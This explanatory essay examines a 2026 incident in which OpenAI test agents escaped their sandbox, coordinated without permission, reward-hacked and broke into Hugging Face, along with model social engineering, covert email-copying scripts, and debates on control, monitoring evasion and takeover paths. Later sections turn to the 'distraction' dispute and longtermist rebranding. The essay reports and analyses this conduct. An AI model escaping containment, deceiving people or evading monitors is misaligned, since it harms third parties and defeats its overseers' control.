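The objection about artificial scenarios also applies to some of the evidence better than the rest. Hugging Face was a real company that nobody had written into the test. OpenAI also found that some of the behaviour had developed in training. During one training run, agents probed their surroundings and contacted one another without permission more and more often, and the training process rewarded some of the probing.

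AI researchers call this reward hacking: a system trained by trial and error finds an unintended way of earning its reward. In a well-known older example, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling to collect the same targets and never finished the race. The July agents did something similar with far greater abilities. Safety researchers had long predicted this behaviour, which requires neither malice nor a wish to be free.

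In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported another kind of deception. In its tests, models from Anthropic and OpenAI had tried social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access or information. Hindustan Times reports 19 recorded actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These show that the models will sometimes try social engineering, but not how often. In the Hugging Face attack, by contrast, one agent proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering.

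OpenAI disclosed another case on 18 November. One of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The company suspected, but was not sure, that the cause was safety training meant to help models resist prompt injection.

### The case that the companies were negligent

Many commentators blamed OpenAI more than its agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several warning signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled the July outage did not realise how serious this was. OpenAI's software for monitoring agents' reasoning was not running on these tests. The company estimates that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

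In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport compares the tests to sending a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will get through without crashing. He says that millions of developers use similar agents with few problems, and that OpenAI made its agents dangerous by removing restrictions. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" from such companies because he thinks they are many discoveries away from superintelligence.

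In *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, Singh (2026) argues that describing agents as "going rogue" attributes their behavior to their autonomy and hides OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions in which they acted. The company had trained the agents to persist and given them wide freedom to choose their methods, which Singh and a co-author call "delegated discretion".

The most detailed sceptical response came from Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They consider the incidents "primarily a security story" and say that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. But they don't think old-fashioned computer security is enough. They distinguish alignment, getting a system to pursue what its developers intend, from control, limiting and monitoring what it can do even if alignment fails. They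 expect additional work on control to bring more benefit than additional work on alignment, and are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up as agents improve.

Many safety researchers are less hopeful, because they expect agents to learn to reason covertly. The monitoring that would have caught the July attack depends on agents writing down what they are doing, so an agent that stopped would be much harder to catch. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at over 10%, and that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

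How far the incident should move anyone's estimate of losing control of AGI depends on a ratio:

odds after = odds before × P(incident if control will fail) ÷ P(incident if control will hold)

If careless companies would have had such an incident either way, the ratio is close to 1 and the estimate should barely change. If the incident was instead five times as likely in a world where people later lose control as in one where they don't, an estimate of 10% should rise to about 36%, and an estimate of 0.1% to about 0.5%. Nobody knows the true ratio, but the negligence argument implies that it is low.

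That argument offers little reassurance, because people can lose control of AGI through carelessness too. The formula's factor for loss of control covers any cause, including a company skipping its own precautions. To keep the estimate low, a sceptic must also assume that companies will be more careful with more dangerous systems. Kapoor and Narayanan had assumed something like this, but now write that they "were too confident that companies would take basic control precautions". They also admit that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and paid too little attention to risks that arise before a product's release.

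They still think the incidents support their view that danger will build up gradually. The agents' behaviour became public while they were "far from causing serious harm" and bad at hiding what they had done, and the reaction was fierce. Richards and colleagues predicted roughly this when they said that people would know in advance. But an early warning helps only if it reaches somebody who understands it and can stop the work, and the people who knew in May did not set off a response that could have prevented what happened in July.

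### Whether software can conspire

Other critics objected to the language used to describe the agents. They directed much of their anger at the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whose popular account described "civilizations" of agents that conspired, felt frustration and sacrificed themselves. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, replied that there is no evidence that the agents in the transcripts felt emotion or understood death, and that the dramatic language distracts from failures by people at OpenAI. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, sided with the consciousness researcher Anil Seth, who made a similar complaint. Seth nonetheless agreed that the agents had done "unexpectedly bad things" and that tests needed much better containment.

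This continues the 2023 complaint by Gebru, Bender and their co-authors about "digital minds". The same reply applies, because a program that breaks into a company's servers causes the same damage whether or not it feels anything.

Social Europe's *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* makes a stronger version of the argument. It defines agency as the ability to originate one's own goals, and says that the agents showed "obedience, not rebellion", because they broke out only to do their assigned tasks better. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate had a similar impression, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things".

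The transcripts fit this only partly. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own tasks, because the results might help the other agents, and OpenAI found that some had stopped reasoning about their own tasks altogether. A few refused to join the attack, calling it unethical. OpenAI thinks the cooperation grew out of training agents to work in teams, so the new goals do not necessarily show independence, but they were still not the goals OpenAI had assigned.

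If critics are right that the agents were merely obedient, that is not very reassuring. One way safety researchers expect control to fail, and a standard example in the AI safety literature, is that a system pursues an assigned goal by means its operators would forbid. This does not require the system to rebel.

### From a break-in to a catastrophe

There is much less evidence beyond that. McGee (2026), in *Here Comes ‘Death by AI’*, expects that agents will soon be able to kill people who stand in their way. Yet he concedes that, apart from military uses and suicides that chatbots may have made more likely, death by AI "isn't really a thing". The July attack exposed private data and took up a lot of engineers' time. It was a serious computer crime, but far from a disaster for society.

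Cyberattacks are the most plausible way for agents to cause large-scale harm soon. Kapoor and Narayanan consider them an urgent danger because agents can carry them out autonomously. They also want separate defences against other specific dangers, such as biological and military ones. They disagree with safety researchers who regard any rogue agent as inherently catastrophic. Russell points out that all the incidents so far have been in cyberspace, but thinks similar ones could easily happen in financial markets.

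People who fear a takeover think it could begin inside an AI company. Agents would first run hidden copies of themselves on the company's computers, then disable the systems that might detect them, and later influence the training of more capable models. The July agents gained administrator access at OpenAI, which is relevant to the first stage. But they did little to hide from people for long, and nothing in either investigation suggests they were planning to take over the company.

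A reader commenting on Newport's article complained that warnings about AI never describe how it would kill everyone, and doubted that even a nuclear war would do so. Another replied that an AI system could shut down electricity, water and telecommunications, after which most people would starve within months. That would be among the worst events in history, but some people would survive in this scenario, which also assumes that nobody could restore the power. No incident in 2026 provides much evidence on either point.

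### Which kinds of "hypothetical" remain

Critics can still call extinction hypothetical because it has never happened, but their complaint that nobody has shown a mechanism is weaker than it was. Bender and Hanna dismissed the idea of machines going rogue as a fantasy, which is hard to reconcile with the 700 agents that attacked a company nobody had told them to attack. The objection that these agents only produced text fails because the text included commands that computers carried out. Critics can still say that nobody has shown how such agents would resist a determined attempt to shut them down, let alone kill everyone.

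Researchers can now also count past cases of AI misbehaviour, though not of extinction. But nobody has a rule for estimating how likely catastrophes are from the number of break-ins, as astronomers have for estimating large asteroid impacts from small ones. More break-ins might even make a catastrophe less likely, if each one led companies to improve their defences. So Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to putting a probability on extinction stands, while estimates of how often agents leave their sandboxes should steadily improve.

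The claim that loss of control gives regulators nothing to act on has fared worst. Governments can require companies to record such incidents, monitor their agents and let outsiders investigate, and they can check all of this on existing systems. Singh notes that OpenAI has backed a proposed American law, the FRONTIER Act, which would make independent verification compulsory. In September the leaders of Finland and Norway called for mandatory tests before release and a legal ban on systems that fail them. Kapoor and Narayanan want companies to be legally liable for what their agents do. Some of the pressure now also comes from the left. In *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Futrelle (2026) urges readers of The Nation to be afraid and "regulate aggressively". People can support any of these measures without agreeing about extinction or believing that AGI is near.

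## Whether talk of extinction drew attention away from present harms

By 2026, people worried about extinction and people worried about existing AI were often asking governments for the same measures. In 2023, though, many of those worried about existing AI thought the other group was harming their cause. The journal Nature made this complaint that June in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. It argued that the idea of all-powerful AI makes countries compete to build it, which encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation. It also objected that a narrow group of executives and technologists was dominating the conversation. Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, told Nature that the industry's open letters were "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert".

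Kapoor and Narayanan had made a similar complaint in March, writing in AI Snake Oil that science-fiction worries had "sucked up the oxygen and diverted resources from real, pressing AI risks". Narayanan added on Twitter that the long-term concerns were valid but that people had "repeatedly strategically deployed" them to divert attention, according to Techdirt's *It’s Good That AI Tech Bros Are Thinking*. The distraction argument does not depend on this accusation about motive, because a sincere warning can draw attention away from other problems just as well as a cynical one.

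Some critics argue that people have limited attention, money and political effort to devote to AI's problems, and that talk of extinction takes some of these away from present harms. Richards and colleagues were among the few to explain how this might happen. They pointed out that people take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so public debate tends to focus on one subject at a time.

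The size of the extinction risk determines whether diverting resources from present harms would be a mistake, but not whether it happened. Concern about a real danger can draw money from other causes, perhaps rightly, while concern about an imaginary one might attract only donors who would never have given to any other AI cause, leaving funding for work on present harms unchanged.

Häggström, who works mainly on the safety side, argues that if the resources for AI's problems are fixed, any increase for safety leaves less for ethics. But he says publicity about safety might also increase the total, and some of the extra could go to ethics. As an invented example, suppose donors spend $100 million a year, $80 million of it on present harms and $20 million on preventing extinction. If the share for extinction doubles to 40% and the total stays the same, work on present harms gets $20 million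 less. If the share doubles but the total also rises to $150 million, work on present harms gets $90 million, $10 million more than before.

Critics could still object that present harms would have received $120 million if the total had grown and the shares had not changed. Spending on present harms rose, so there was no outright loss, but it might have risen faster without the talk of extinction.

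### What people worry about after reading the warnings

The best evidence concerns public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans for the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons for the second, and 4,800 Americans for the third. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

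Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant it would be. The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause extinction by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third.

If the distraction argument were true of individual readers, the same headlines should have lowered ratings of immediate harms. Mostly they did not:

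| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

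A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three would pass the usual 5% threshold by luck alone.

The only result that supports the critics comes from the second experiment, where people's ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points. The fall narrowly misses the threshold, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. However, the third experiment included only Americans, so it could not show whether the earlier fall came from British readers. In every group in the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

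AI Safety Fundamentals' *Are AI safety and AI ethics memetic rivals?* reports a stronger result from an earlier and much less thorough survey, in which students became more supportive of tackling problems in AI ethics after the researcher prompted them to think about AI safety.

These experiments count against the idea that reading about extinction makes people care less about bias or job losses, but they are less informative about choices between extinction risk and present harms. A participant can rate both nine out of ten, but newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The experiments also added extinction headlines to what participants already knew, while in a newspaper an article about extinction might replace one about wrongful arrests. By February 2024, most of the control group had probably already heard such warnings, which would make the effect of five more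 headlines look smaller.

### News coverage, searches and grants

Extinction does not seem to have dominated news coverage of AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a study of coverage in 27 countries, ranked existential risks fifth of six categories. Societal risks came first, followed by legal and rights-related ones. But environmental risks came last, so at least one of the harms that critics wanted people to discuss got less coverage than existential risks. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists emphasise tangible social harms more than researchers do.

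The most thorough attempt to measure other kinds of attention is a forum post, Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* (2023). Grunewald, who worked in AI governance, acknowledged that he was closer to the people worried about extinction. He complained that both sides kept asserting their answers without looking for evidence.

He first compared Google searches for fourteen topics before and after the publicity of spring 2023. The topics included harms such as algorithmic bias, prominent critics such as Bender, and organisations that work on present harms. Searches rose for eleven of the fourteen. He then estimated how much of the change was due to interest in existential risk, using a model that allowed for growing interest in AI generally. For ten topics, he could not distinguish the effect from zero. Interest in existential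 risk seemed to increase searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and to reduce searches for copyright and "AI ethics".

Grunewald mentioned only copyright as a possible exception, but his figures also show a slightly negative effect on "AI ethics". He admitted that the model was surely wrong in some respects, because other events could have affected several topics at once. He also found that critics of the extinction warnings gained Twitter followers faster during the controversy, so arguing against the warnings evidently brought some of them a larger audience. Meredith Whittaker, who had called the warnings a "ghost story", saw a sudden jump, as did Bender and Narayanan.

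To assess funding, he looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics groups. The last column below shows each grant's amount divided by its duration.

| Funder and recipient | 2021 grant | 2023 grant | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford to the Algorithmic Justice League | $570,000 over 5 years | $1.33 million over 3 years | $114,000, then $443,000 |
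| Ford to DAIR | $1 million over 3 years | $1.1 million over 2 years | $333,000, then $550,000 |
| MacArthur to AI for the People | $200,000 over 2 years | $350,000 over 2 years | $100,000, then $175,000 |
| MacArthur to DAIR | $1 million over 2 years | None listed | $500,000, then unknown |

Ford made both of its 2023 grants in August, after the pause letter and the extinction statement. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying over how many years. This is good evidence that funders did not abandon the field, but weaker evidence about what happened later, since foundations often take months to decide on a grant. DAIR's funding was also less secure than Ford's increase suggests. Once Ford's older grant ended, DAIR would get less per year from Ford and MacArthur than it had in 2021, unless MacArthur renewed its grant.

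Most importantly, the list leaves out what donors were spending on AI safety. Bristow and colleagues describe the critics' complaint as one about a "resource imbalance", and some people on the safety side deny that there is one. Grants to only one side cannot show who is right. If the Algorithmic Justice League's income had doubled while AI safety groups' income tripled, the imbalance would have grown even though the League had more money.

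### Laws and lawmakers' time

Talk of extinction does not appear to have crowded present harms out of politics. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the first major American policy on AI after the warnings about extinction, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses, though President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, had warned the same month the order was issued that talk of hypothetical harms shifts "valuable resources and legislative attention", but she called the order "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress also introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and election interference in the second half of 2023, though introducing a bill takes far less effort than passing one.

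The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, also covers both kinds of harm. It sets rules for AI in areas such as hiring and policing, and separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. But the European Commission's 2021 proposal already focused on uses such as hiring, so the Act's rules on present harms show only that later warnings about extinction did not lead lawmakers to drop those rules.

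The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 fits the critics' account better. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said they did not mean to play down bias or misinformation, which they thought existing international processes and national governments could handle better. Grunewald accepted the summit as some evidence that existential risk had crowded out present harms, but thought it natural for an international meeting to focus on a global danger, just as environmental summits discuss climate change more than litter.

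That is a reasonable defence of the agenda, but it assumes that the other processes were getting enough attention. Britain's House of Lords shared the critics' concern. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it warned that exaggerated fears about human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

Part of the critics' complaint is about who advises lawmakers. Bristow and colleagues report that critics see the safety side as better organised and better at recruiting students and getting sympathetic people into influential positions. If that is true, the effect would come before there was any law to examine, because an adviser can influence which witnesses a committee hears, which problems its staff have time to study and which proposals never become bills.

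To find out whether talk of extinction drew lawmakers' attention away from present harms, someone would have to compare hearings, staffing and drafting time before and after the spring of 2023, and estimate what lawmakers would otherwise have done. The final text of a law cannot show this, and neither can a survey of the public. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people talk about AI, likewise lists agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions, though it treats Hoes and Gilardi's results as evidence against distraction in individuals.

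### A philosophical assessment

Swoboda and colleagues tried to state the distraction argument in a form that philosophers could test. In their version, talk of extinction distracts from present harms because it has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies turn the discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to turn legislation towards the future too.

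They doubt every step of this argument. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the investment and the fear. Executives dominate policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually did so by playing risks down. Companies still worry about present harms that damage their brands. Google's chief executive called biased and historically inaccurate images from its Gemini model "unacceptable", and the company took the feature offline. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

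Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim of distraction is "largely unsupported". That is a fair judgment of critics who stated the claim as fact, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Newsom's veto of one catastrophic-risk bill doesn't show how much of the legislature's time the bill took. The paper by Swoboda and colleagues also adds little independent evidence on funding and search interest, because it relies on Grunewald for both.

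Their list of four effects also omits the simplest version of the argument, Richards and colleagues' point that attention is finite. They do answer that point, saying that attention is not always zero-sum and that a danger as broad as extinction can lead people to consider many smaller ones. But they accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, someone worried about bias may want developers to spend their time removing prejudice from training data, which someone worried about superintelligence may consider useless.

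Grunewald came to regard the dispute as unimportant. He argued that people who agreed about the size of the risks would mostly agree about how much attention each deserved. He is probably right, but governments have to divide their budgets while people still disagree, so it helps to know whether spending on one problem reduces spending on another.

### Whether the same remedies serve both

Defenders usually answer that nobody has to choose between addressing present harms and addressing extinction risk. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) makes this case against Nature's editorial. He argues that governments need to regulate both kinds of risk, and that ignoring either would hamper their efforts. He adds that early decisions about a technology can limit what people can do about it later.

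His main objection is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He suggests commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very rough guide, and thinks the acceptable risk of extinction should be no higher. This is a good answer to anyone who wants people to stop discussing extinction altogether, but it does not help much with dividing a budget, because a risk can be too serious to ignore and still deserve less money than another.

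Other defenders argue that work on present harms is itself a way to prevent extinction. Brauner and Chan made that case in Time in 2023, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*. Dori-Hacohen argues in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) that existing AI could worsen other existential risks. Bristow and colleagues note that both camps also want companies to assess the impact of their systems.

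Critics can reply that if the remedies are the same, governments can adopt them because of present harms, without mentioning extinction. Swoboda and colleagues examine a related argument, that preventing human recklessness and misuse would also deal with the existential risk. They respond that someone may have to study the extreme scenarios to find out which kinds of recklessness matter most. That justifies some research on extinction, though not necessarily a public campaign about it.

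Remedies for extinction risk can also conflict with remedies for present harms. If warnings about extinction lead companies to keep their models more secret, as Kapoor and Narayanan feared, outside researchers will find it harder to discover security flaws. An attempt to prevent extinction would then worsen a present harm even if it cost no money.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers also do little work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. Computer security is the clearest area where the two could work together. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan listed it among the real problems that talk of extinction was depriving of resources, but the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack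 in 2026 came from AI safety nonprofits.

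## Whether commitments changed along with the name

If the same laws would reduce both present harms and the risk of extinction, a legislator can support them without asking about anyone's motives. But people deciding whether to trust a warning may still want to know whether those giving it have stated their real reasons. Critics who allege deliberate concealment need stronger evidence than those who say that longtermists found a new argument for an old conclusion, or that newcomers absorbed longtermist values without noticing.

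### What longtermists wrote about wording

Scott Alexander's 2022 post, *Long termism vs existential risk*, contains some of the best evidence for the critics. He worried that the word "longtermism" might do harm in "branding situations", and wrote that talking about existential risk instead "forestalls attacks" about neglecting people who are suffering now. He was advising a change of wording because of how listeners react, which is close to what critics would need to prove concealment. However, he gave this advice on a public forum, and he added that philosophers whose real motive is longtermism should say so.

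It was not clear in 2022 that the new wording would be more popular. In his comment under the post, MacAskill described tests by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation close to effective altruism, in which the public reacted about equally well to longtermism and existential risk. The terms "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" did better than "existential risk". When the researchers asked how much governments should prepare for about ten dangers, AI came last. MacAskill also noticed that many people hated the idea of AI risk, which they associated with "tech bros" and doomsday cults. On that evidence, someone who only wanted approval would have kept talking about future generations or pandemics and avoided AI.

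Zabel (2023), in *EA and Longtermism*, made a fuller case for changing the message in a post published on 2 June 2023, three days after the extinction statement. She led the Open Philanthropy team that tried to bring more people into longtermist work. She argued that the word "longtermism" misled listeners because it suggests sustainability and far-off concerns, while many longtermists were by then worried mainly about dangers that might be only years away. She preferred to tell people that they and their loved ones might die because a small group was being reckless with technology. She wrote that if her colleagues woke up with no memory of the movement's history, they would be unlikely to reinvent longtermism as the best way to interest people in an urgent danger.

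Zabel says she wrote the post as a memo in July 2022, before the pause letter and Torres's Salon article, when the movement was about to launch MacAskill's book. She was therefore not responding to the criticism of 2023, although she may have had earlier critics in mind.

Zabel did not say she had given up longtermism. She offered the idea as a way for longtermists to have more impact "by their lights", and wanted to keep the word "longtermism" wherever it was accurate. She also warned that work on existential risk might one day conflict with longtermist goals, for example if the welfare of digital minds turned out to matter more than keeping AI under control. People who cared only about existential risk would then be less useful allies. This fits the milder version of the charge, that the conclusion stays the same while the argument for it changes.

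Zabel's view doesn't fit Weiss-Blatt's "Trojan horse" account, because she wanted recruiters to mention AI sooner. She found it "a bit dicey" to introduce people to effective altruism when recruiters expected them to end up working on existential risk.

A commenter on Barnes's complaint about the disappearing word made a better argument for the critics. The commenter thought it very misleading to warn that AI could "kill you and everyone you know" while taking seriously only catastrophes that kill everybody. By the commenter's estimate, effective altruists typically don't count a disaster as existential if more than about 0.01% of people survive, which is 800,000 out of eight billion. A listener who fears for their own life would want protection from a disaster with a million survivors just as much. A speaker who gives this warning but would not work to prevent that disaster has misrepresented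 their own priorities, even if the warning is true.

### Open Philanthropy's change of name

Open Philanthropy changed the name of its longtermist work in mid-2023. Two years earlier, in *Open Philanthropy's New Co-CEO*, Karnofsky had described his focus as causes "directly aimed at affecting the very long-run future". On 10 May, *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* (Berger, 2023) still referred to a "Longtermism portfolio", which had received about 30% of the organisation's funding up to the end of 2022. By 29 September, when it advertised a round of jobs, Open Philanthropy (2023) was calling the work "Global Catastrophic Risks".

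The organisation was open about the old name. A footnote to the advertisement gave the recruitment team's former title, and Open Philanthropy's detailed job listing described the whole group as "formerly known as the Longtermism team".

The following month, Cotra, Hazell and colleagues (2023) took public questions in *AMA*, and one reader asked why the name had changed. Cotra replied that people do not need "a long-termist philosophical stance" to work on risks from AI or biology. She said the organisation had chosen the new name from a few candidates after a survey, and that it did not imply any particular change in strategy. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grants on AI governance, added that "global catastrophic risks" had been the original name and linked to a 2015 post that used it. The new label is therefore older than the one it replaced, since MacAskill did not propose the word "longtermism"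 until 2017.

Critics can fairly point to Cotra's statement that the strategy was the same. An organisation that had stopped caring about distant generations would probably have changed some of its grants. But one that had always funded work against dangers it expected within decades could keep the same grants whether or not its staff still cared about distant generations, so readers cannot infer the staff's motives from unchanged grants.

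Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, wrote that the risks from AI and biology "aren't only 'long-term' issues". The word "only" leaves room for a longtermist reason too. He also announced a plan to roughly double spending on catastrophic risks over the next few years, if the organisation could find good enough projects. His reasons were that the organisation had less money than before, that another large funder had disappeared, and that AI was advancing quickly and had the attention of governments. These reasons for raising spending don't appeal to future generations, but someone who already valued the far future highly could accept them all.

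New names also had a more practical motive. After the fraud at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a prominent effective altruist, Berger wanted more independence from a "community and brand" that his organisation could not control.

Other organisations changed their labels at about the same time. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, both appear in Barnes's list:

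| What changed | Old name | New name | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's portfolio, 2023 | Longtermism | Global Catastrophic Risks | The risks are not only long-term |
| Giving What We Can's cause area, 2023 | Creating a better future | Reducing global catastrophic risks | Donors may have different motives |
| Longview's fund, 2023 | Longtermism Fund | Emerging Challenges Fund | None for the name itself |
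| Open Philanthropy's AI programme, 2025 | Potential Risks from Advanced AI | Navigating Transformative AI | To show its full scope and correct misconceptions |

Barnes guessed that the 2023 changes were "almost entirely" about public relations. He thought it would be "somewhat deceptive" to make a change only for that reason while the motive stayed longtermist. Zabel answered that public relations was not her main reason and that shorter timelines had made her favour the new term more strongly. A researcher at Giving What We Can also denied that his organisation's change was about image. He found longtermism very compelling, was disappointed to see people move away from it, and said the renamed category could still include projects that make sense only to a longtermist.

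His answer supports part of the charge, because it shows longtermist commitments continuing under a label that does not mention them. But he gave that answer publicly, to anyone who asked. The label could still mislead donors who did not read his explanation, even if nobody intended it to.

The later renaming of Open Philanthropy's AI programme followed the same pattern. In its *AI Program Update* (2025), Open Philanthropy said that most of the work it funded was still meant to prevent catastrophes. It added in a longer explanation that the work could also be described as reducing "the risk of humanity missing the highest-upside outcomes", which is close to the "potential" in the definition of existential risk. The whole organisation has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, partly because people, including journalists it reports having met, kept confusing it with other groups.

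### What the public dislikes

The rebranding charge holds only if listeners objected to longtermism itself, rather than just misunderstanding the word. In November 2024, Rethink Priorities published *Testing Framings of EA and Longtermism*, three pilot studies that help show whether the public does object.

In one study, about 2,100 American adults rated nine ideas. Some saw only each idea's name, some only a description, and some both. The description of longtermism called "positively influencing the long-term future" a key moral priority and mentioned a future hundreds or thousands of years away. Longtermism did badly in all three groups, including the one that saw only the description, so the unfamiliar word cannot be the whole explanation. Participants chose it most often as their least favorite idea and least often as their favorite. Global catastrophic risk reduction was fairly popular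 with or without a description.

In another study, about 1,200 British adults saw names and descriptions together. They liked AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction best, and longtermism least by a wide margin. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 70% of people would choose effective giving, the second least liked idea, over longtermism.

These results give longtermists a clear reason to talk about something else, but they came more than a year after Open Philanthropy's change. In November 2023 a Rethink Priorities researcher told Barnes that he knew of no study directly comparing the two approaches, and that nobody could be sure which was better for public relations. People in the movement could still have guessed the results. Forecasters on a prediction website gave a 70% chance that Americans would like the term "existential risk reduction" more than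 "longtermism", which turned out to be true. But they were wrong on four of the other five questions about the studies, so their guesses were not very reliable.

The remaining study tested a moderate and a more controversial description of each cause on about 1,400 Americans. For AI, the moderate description was about making advanced AI safe through research and regulation, and the controversial one said that AI could threaten "the extinction of humanity". People generally liked the controversial versions less, though how much less varied by cause. A campaigner interested only in popularity would probably have avoided the word "extinction" as well as "longtermism", but the Center for AI Safety built its 2023 statement around extinction.

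Rethink Priorities warned readers not to rely too heavily on these pilots, because different descriptions might give different results. The studies also measured what the public likes, so they cannot show what longtermists believe.

The movement has paid for such research openly. Open Philanthropy's *Rethink Priorities Effective Altruism Brand Strategy Research* records a grant of $88,240 for experiments on "different branding strategies", and Manifund's *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding* is a public request for money for the same kind of work. Critics are right that people in the movement treat longtermism partly as a branding problem, but publishing the grants and results suggests that they are not trying to hide it.

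### What people in the movement believe

Surveys of effective altruists have produced mixed results. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that active members generally found AI and existential risk less promising than global health or animal welfare. A commenter who had run much larger surveys called this overstated. In those surveys, global poverty was only slightly ahead of AI risk, animal welfare was well behind both, and the most committed members favoured longtermist causes.

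Gleiberman found a similar pattern in the movement's writings, with the core more interested in AI than the newcomers were. But a survey about causes cannot separate longtermists from people who fear for their own lives, because both would choose AI risk and the researchers would count it as a longtermist cause either way. A better question would be whether respondents would still put AI first if they had to ignore everyone born after today.

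A member of the Effective Institutions Project, which helps donors improve important institutions, told Barnes that the project's rough calculations favoured preventing global catastrophes even over a ten-year period, for donors who could accept very uncertain estimates. The AI safety researcher who had told Barnes that she was not a longtermist gave a simpler reason for preventing them. A disaster that killed nearly everyone would kill most of whatever group a person cares about, so people don't have to be impartial to want to prevent it.

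Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three outsiders who later investigated the Hugging Face attack, gave Barnes an answer that better supports the critics. He thought that preventing catastrophes would probably do more good for people alive today than other causes would, because those who survived might have lives more than 1,000 times better. His examples included immortality, much greater intelligence and running many copies of oneself. This argument does not depend on future generations, yet it contains much of what Gebru and Torres mean by transhumanism. So people can sincerely drop longtermism and keep other parts of the TESCREAL bundle, which gives some support to the version of the charge about inherited values.

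Longtermism may also still affect how funders choose between causes. A participant in *Should we spend a lot of time talking about longtermist philosophy?* relayed a remark by Max Nadeau, who joined Open Philanthropy's AI safety team in October 2023. Nadeau reportedly thought nobody needs longtermism to support work on catastrophic risks, but that it was "clearly important" to how Open Philanthropy set its priorities. If this second-hand account is accurate, Cotra's explanation was true of the people doing the work but left out part of what the organisation believed.

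*Talking about longtermism isn't very important* argues that people should say less about longtermism because most high-priority work does not need it. That is a sensible reason for a researcher to keep quiet about longtermism, but a weaker one for a funder dividing money between malaria and AI, since how much each receives could depend on the value of future people.

### People who joined later

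The rebranding charge cannot apply to Hinton and Bengio, because neither had been a longtermist, though Bengio did cite Bostrom and may have borrowed some longtermist concepts. Both had spent their careers building neural networks, and they began to warn the public after they shortened their timelines. If concern for distant generations had been their main motive, they would already have had a reason to speak when their forecasts were longer, because a catastrophe in 2080 would prevent nearly as many future lives as one in 2030. The change in their forecasts therefore explains the timing of their warnings better than a change in their ethics does.

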